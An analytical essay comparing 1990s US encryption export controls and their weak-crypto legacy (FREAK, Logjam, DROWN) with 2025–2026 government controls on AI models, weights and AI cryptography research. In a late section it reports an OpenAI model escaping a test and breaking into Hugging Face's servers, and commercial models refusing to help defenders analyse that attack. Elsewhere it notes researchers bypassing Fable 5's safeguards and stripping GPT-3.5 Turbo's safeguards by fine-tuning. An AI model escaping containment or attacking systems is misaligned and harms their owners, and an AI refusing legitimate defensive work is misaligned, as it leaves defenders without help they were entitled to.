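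In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network, could change the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for an export-grade key. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key within hours, decrypt the connection and steal passwords. More than a third of the websites that offered encrypted connections were vulnerable at the time.

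Logjam, which followed in May, did the same to the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. It exploited a flaw in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, so it needed no bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. They estimated that they could attack 7 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

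A third attack, DROWN, was disclosed in 2016, after Kehl and colleagues had published their report, but it strengthens their case. It threatened even people whose browsers didn't support weak encryption. The attacker records a modern connection, then sends many carefully chosen messages to a server that has the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, a protocol from the 1990s. SSLv2 includes 40-bit export ciphers, which the attacker can break by trying every key. The server's replies gradually reveal the secret that protects the recorded connection. The researchers did this in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing, and found that a third of all servers with encrypted web connections were vulnerable.

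The FREAK and Logjam attacks are the best evidence in the argument about costs. They affected Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years or more after the government gave up the policy. Kehl and colleagues go a little far in calling them a "direct result" of splitting products into domestic and export versions. The controls explain why the weak modes existed, but not why engineers left them in place for so long, and FREAK also needed an unrelated mistake in the browsers. The researchers found the flaws themselves and did not report victims. The attacks are also better evidence about rules that require weak encryption than about key escrow, where the cipher can stay at full strength and the danger lies in the stored keys.

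### Foreign governments and civil liberties

Kehl and colleagues do not count diplomatic costs separately, but they cite the OECD and the European Commission to show that key recovery had no support abroad and therefore could not work. In its guidelines, the OECD told governments to avoid "unjustified obstacles to trade" and warned against laws that limit users' choice of encryption. Kehl and colleagues call the guidelines a statement against key escrow, which is too strong because the OECD also accepted that national policies might allow lawful access to keys or readable text. The guidelines were still a defeat for the United States, which had wanted a common system, because they left the choice to each country.

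The Commission's report was a clearer rejection. It found that the American proposals threatened privacy and economic growth and would probably not work anyway.

The policy also gave foreigners a reason to distrust American products. From 1996, the international edition of Lotus Notes, an email and office program, used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the NSA, which then had to guess only the other 40. The Swedish government was already using the program when it learned of this arrangement. By 1998, the advisory committee's working group was complaining that foreign governments and security firms often told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. The claim was false, but products like Lotus Notes made it believable. Hoffman and colleagues found foreign companies using the American rules in their advertising, usually to suggest that American products involved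 red tape and possibly weak encryption.

On civil liberties, Kehl and colleagues argue mostly from principle. They object to the restrictions on publishing source code, and to the controls giving Americans who wrote to family or colleagues abroad less privacy than those who wrote to each other at home. They do not estimate how many people this exposed. They also note that the US government later spent over $120 million on internet freedom, much of it on tools that use strong encryption to get around censorship, which shows that it came to value encryption for the same purposes as its critics.

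Some supporters of encryption have since questioned how much privacy the victory brought. In a talk at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that it had helped corporate surveillance to grow. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit over Snuffle was part of the original dispute, replied in a blog post, *The sins of the 90s*, that he found the claim puzzling. The end of the export controls was probably not a major cause, since companies could track their customers whether or not a connection was encrypted. But encrypting data on its way to a company does not limit what the company does with the data afterwards, so the victory did not protect users from these companies, many of which had belonged to the coalition.

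### Did the controls work?

The report's main evidence that the controls failed is a June 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues. Kehl and colleagues cite its count of more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries, which includes distributors as well as manufacturers. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, led by Britain and Germany. That was 149 more products than in December 1997, and at least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. They judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

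Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies and other groups that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five authors worked at the research division of Network Associates, an American security company. The authors had little time and gathered most of their new information from web pages. These facts don't make the count wrong, and a reader could check it against the list of products in the appendix. But the survey counted products, not users, so a product that sold a few hundred copies counted as much as one that sold millions.

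Some of the foreign products used American ciphers. At least 36 used Blowfish, which Bruce Schneier designed and published in 1993. The controls could stop an American company from exporting a program that used Blowfish, but a foreign programmer could still read how the cipher worked and write one.

The survey shows that strong encryption had spread by 1999, but the controls were meant only to delay its spread, as even an EFF-hosted page opposed to them acknowledged. Froomkin, quoted by Kehl and colleagues, describes the aim more specifically as keeping strong "mass-market cryptography" from becoming widely available abroad. The controls did much better by that standard.

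Arguing against the controls, Alan Davidson told Congress in May 1999 that criminals and hostile states could already buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers, while honest people abroad still lacked it in the ordinary software they used. He thought this showed that the policy punished the wrong people, but it also means that ordinary products had stayed weak through the first years of the commercial web, as officials had wanted. Brokat's success is consistent with this, because the company had a market only as long as the common browsers had weak encryption abroad.

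Weak encryption in ordinary products could help the NSA even if its most careful targets used something better. *It Came From Planet Clipper* explains that an encrypted message used to stand out because it suggested that the sender had something to hide. Once everybody encrypts, the important messages are hard to pick out, and even studying who is communicating with whom becomes harder. Many targets are also careless and use whatever comes with the computer. Delaying the spread of strong encryption by several years could therefore have been valuable to the NSA.

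Jarvis and Martin are more sceptical, writing that by the early 1990s the controls were increasingly failing to stop the spread of cryptography, as research became international and free programs such as PGP circulated. But because manufacturers often sold one weak version everywhere, the controls would still have slowed the spread of strong cryptography. The NSA could thus read more foreign traffic for a while only because these weak products gave ordinary people worse protection.

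Whether the delay was worth it depends on what the agencies learned from the traffic, and most of that remains secret. ESI declared in 1998 that the controls had no discernible effect on national security, but an economic think tank could not have known this. The NSA could have known, but it also had an interest in keeping the controls. The argument that the delay succeeded has a plausible mechanism and some support from the controls' opponents, but there is no public measure of the benefit to compare with the costs.

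## The encryption precedent in arguments over AI models and weights

Writers on AI seldom ask whether the 1990s controls delayed the spread of encryption. Most draw a simpler lesson from the Crypto Wars, that governments cannot control what people can copy. Few seem to cite Kehl and colleagues for it.

### Who uses the precedent

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites Kehl and colleagues for the claim that the export controls failed because code is easy to copy. Gomes argues that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", so governments should regulate chips instead. Kehl and colleagues give a fuller explanation, with foreign suppliers and a political coalition mattering at least as much as copying. Copying alone can't explain the timing, since the encryption program PGP was abroad soon after its release in 1991 and most of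 the limits lasted until 2000.

As a remedy, Gomes proposes new AI chips that would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some of their capability if they missed regular compliance checks. Kehl and colleagues proposed nothing similar, and their main example of a government control inside a chip is Clipper. Blaze thought Clipper would have failed anyway because of its cost once software encryption was nearly free. AI developers have no similar alternative, because they cannot train a leading model without specialised chips, which very few companies design or make. But older chips without the controls would stay in use for years. Gomes also accepts that governments could use the controls to suppress research or favour certain companies, and wants several parties to approve any use of them.

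*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) also cites Kehl and colleagues, but only for a background sentence on how the encryption controls ended. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws much the same parallel as Gomes and takes its history from Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau's book *Privacy on the Line*.

The 2024 consultation on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was a likely place for more citations, since NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had read Kehl and colleagues' draft. NTIA (2024) received more than 300 comments. In New America's own filing, *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, but their section on history is about open-source software, not the Crypto Wars.

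Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, made the encryption argument to NTIA without citing "Doomed to Repeat History?". Castro wrote that limiting the lawful distribution of encryption had no impact on whether bad actors got it. This is overstated, since the controls kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software abroad for years. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* nevertheless recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, as Castro wanted.

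### The controls on AI models

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of closed models under export control if developers had trained them with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. This was the first American rule on weights, and it exempted published ones, much as the encryption rules of 2000 exempted public source code. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, so there is no record of how it would have worked. China's draft controls of October 2026 would also exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

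The American order of 12 June 2026 was new in covering the use of a hosted model, which people reach over the internet while its developer keeps the weights. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

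Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The White House had already asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and he had declined, according to a post by the presidential adviser David Sacks that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Encryption firms, which like Anthropic wanted a control lifted, had similarly argued that comparable products were available abroad. Anthropic's tests addressed the Amazon report but not the wider risk that someone would find a more general way around the safeguards. Nobody had, but it would have been serious because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that Anthropic considers better than any other at finding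 and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after about 18 days offline. Mythos 5 returned at first only to approved American organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to new models for testing, quick warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. It is unclear whether the promises were a condition of lifting the controls, but the exchange resembles Gore's 1996 offer to ease export limits for firms that committed to key recovery.

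### AI that breaks encryption

Meanwhile, the government and the AI companies were privately discussing encryption itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption in use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

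On 2 December 2026 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the older encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat.

Reuters then reported that all three companies had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all had complied. Two unnamed sources in the Reuters story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said the agency was considering further measures, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on customers' use of AI to find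 flaws in encryption, and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

In the 1990s, U.S. officials worried that encryption would be too strong for them to break. Now they worry that AI will make it too weak to protect the country, and they want everyone to adopt stronger encryption. But the NSA still breaks codes, and if it alone found a new weakness, it could use the flaw against foreign targets before anyone fixed it. Outsiders could not tell how long it had kept the flaw secret.

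In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) compares the proposals to the Clipper Chip. The parallel is loose, because Clipper gave the government access to messages and did not limit research. Castro's example of Blaze is stronger, because Blaze's discovery shows why outsiders need to be free to look for flaws. A closer precedent is Inman's voluntary system, in which researchers showed the NSA their papers before publication. One of Reuters' sources also raised Adleman's old worry that the government might classify a researcher's work. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose the right to see their own results.

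The case for some secrecy is strong. Anyone who learns of a weakness can exploit it until the affected systems are replaced, and spies can store encrypted traffic today to read later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Castro also favours responsible disclosure, in which researchers, before publishing, give the people who can fix a flaw time to do so. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who controls the delay and whether the research should stop.

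A pause in American research does not stop work elsewhere. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up much of the time Americans had to find the weaknesses first.

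### How far the comparison holds

Model weights most resemble 1990s encryption software in how easily they can be copied. Weights are a file, and a developer who has published them cannot call them back, just as Zimmermann could not call back PGP. Gomes takes this as a reason not to rely on restrictions. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* instead argues that open weights need more care than ordinary open-source software, because release is irreversible and users can easily strip out a model's safeguards. Gomes points out that researchers also removed the safeguards of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can close the service that made this possible, while nobody can do the same for weights on other people's machines. Easy copying is a good reason not to restrict weights that are already public,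 but it is an equally good reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights.

The benefit to a country of holding back its own models depends on what others release. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026, and that independent measures put it within one generation of the best American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests a gap of quarters rather than years, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a few months. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap.

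The gap is larger for hacking, the skill behind the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test by British and American government institutes in which models had to get through a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in a web browser component, the best closed models ran code of their choice about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them.

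A lead of some months is still a delay, which is all the encryption controls aimed for. It is worth having if defenders use the time to fix what the best models can break, but it will not keep a capability from a determined rival for long.

Tighter control of hosted models might also lengthen the lead. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of large-scale covert "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues had already warned that rivals could copy a model this way without its weights, which they thought made limits on publishing weights futile. If Kratsios is right, part of the foreign supply depends on American services. Foreign encryption firms also borrowed from Americans, but for a cipher like Blowfish they needed only Schneier's published description.

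The largest difference between encryption software and AI models is the cost of making an equivalent. One programmer could write PGP, and by 1999 companies in 35 countries were making encryption products. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, with two countries controlling about 90 per cent of the computing power. An agreement among so few producers is conceivable, whereas the United States could not persuade even the OECD to back key recovery. But any one producer can undo an agreement by publishing its weights. NTIA said in 2024 that if other capable countries do not restrict their models, the risks remain whatever the United States does.

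Running a copy of a model costs much less than training it, but can still be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Smaller open models run on computers people already own, as PGP did, so their spread looks more like that of encryption.

The encryption precedent is a poor guide to hosted models. Copies of PGP kept working whatever Washington decided, but Fable 5 stopped for everybody on the day of the order. Officials therefore have a control over hosted models that they never had over software on foreign machines, though they may lose trust later by using it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the French president warned against building on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the possibility alone that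 Washington would deny access to GPS led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. A smaller example from the Crypto Wars is the Swedish government's discovery that Lotus Notes gave part of its keys to the NSA.

Both kinds of control hurt Americans because companies could not easily separate them from foreigners. Many software firms sold the weak version to everyone, while Anthropic served no one. Even with a working nationality check, American companies would have had trouble complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that these companies might have to control every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, and that use by a foreign employee could count as an export. But the encryption controls weakened products for years, while the June order lasted less than three weeks and has no clear counterpart to the FREAK and Logjam attacks.

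Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, which invokes the Clipper Chip, describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so Hugging Face investigated with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The refusals came from the companies' safeguards, not an export rule, but a rule that left only such models on the market would have the same effect.

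However, encryption is mainly a defensive tool, while AI models can be used to attack as well as defend. A criminal can use strong encryption to hide evidence but not to find a way into a bank. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a defensive use, Google's AI agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. Kehl and colleagues could assume that wider use of strong encryption made most people safer. Whether wider use of AI models does the same depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, which may differ between a bank with a large security team and a small hospital.

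The legal comparison is also incomplete. NTIA noted that some commenters consider sharing weights to be protected speech, as some courts have held for open-source software. CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology's filing, advised the government that it might have to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment. But the 1990s rulings concerned source code, which programmers read and write to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads in that way, so they are more like the compiled programs that those cases barely addressed. Researchers do study weights, though, and publish what they learn. Even if courts accept weights as speech, the government could restrict them for a strong enough reason. Limits on cryptography papers would be harder to defend, a problem the Justice Department had recognised by 1980.

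### Controls short of a general ban

Defenders of controls do not need to show that a government can stop a technology from spreading. In the 2024 consultation, the Center for AI Policy asked for better forecasts of dangerous capabilities and a way to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available (*NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights*, 2024). *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which a developer must demonstrate safety to gain permission to be more open. The best argument for such measures is that a mistaken release is permanent, while users lose only some months if a model is delayed by mistake. Regulators would also have few models to test, because, unlike with encryption, few developers can build the most capable ones.

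Anthropic objected to the June order, but it believes the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The order had no published criteria. Judge Patel had objected to a similar lack of safeguards in the encryption licences. VandeHei reports that the administration has also privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reasons were good.

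Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted regulators to measure how much harm open models add to what closed models and the internet already allow, and they warned against using computing power as a stand-in for danger. They identified sexual images of children as one area where open models had clearly added harm. NTIA noted that people make such images with models far too small to meet the government's definition of a high-risk system.

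Foreign developers are the harder problem. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could warn defenders about the model but had no power to postpone its release.
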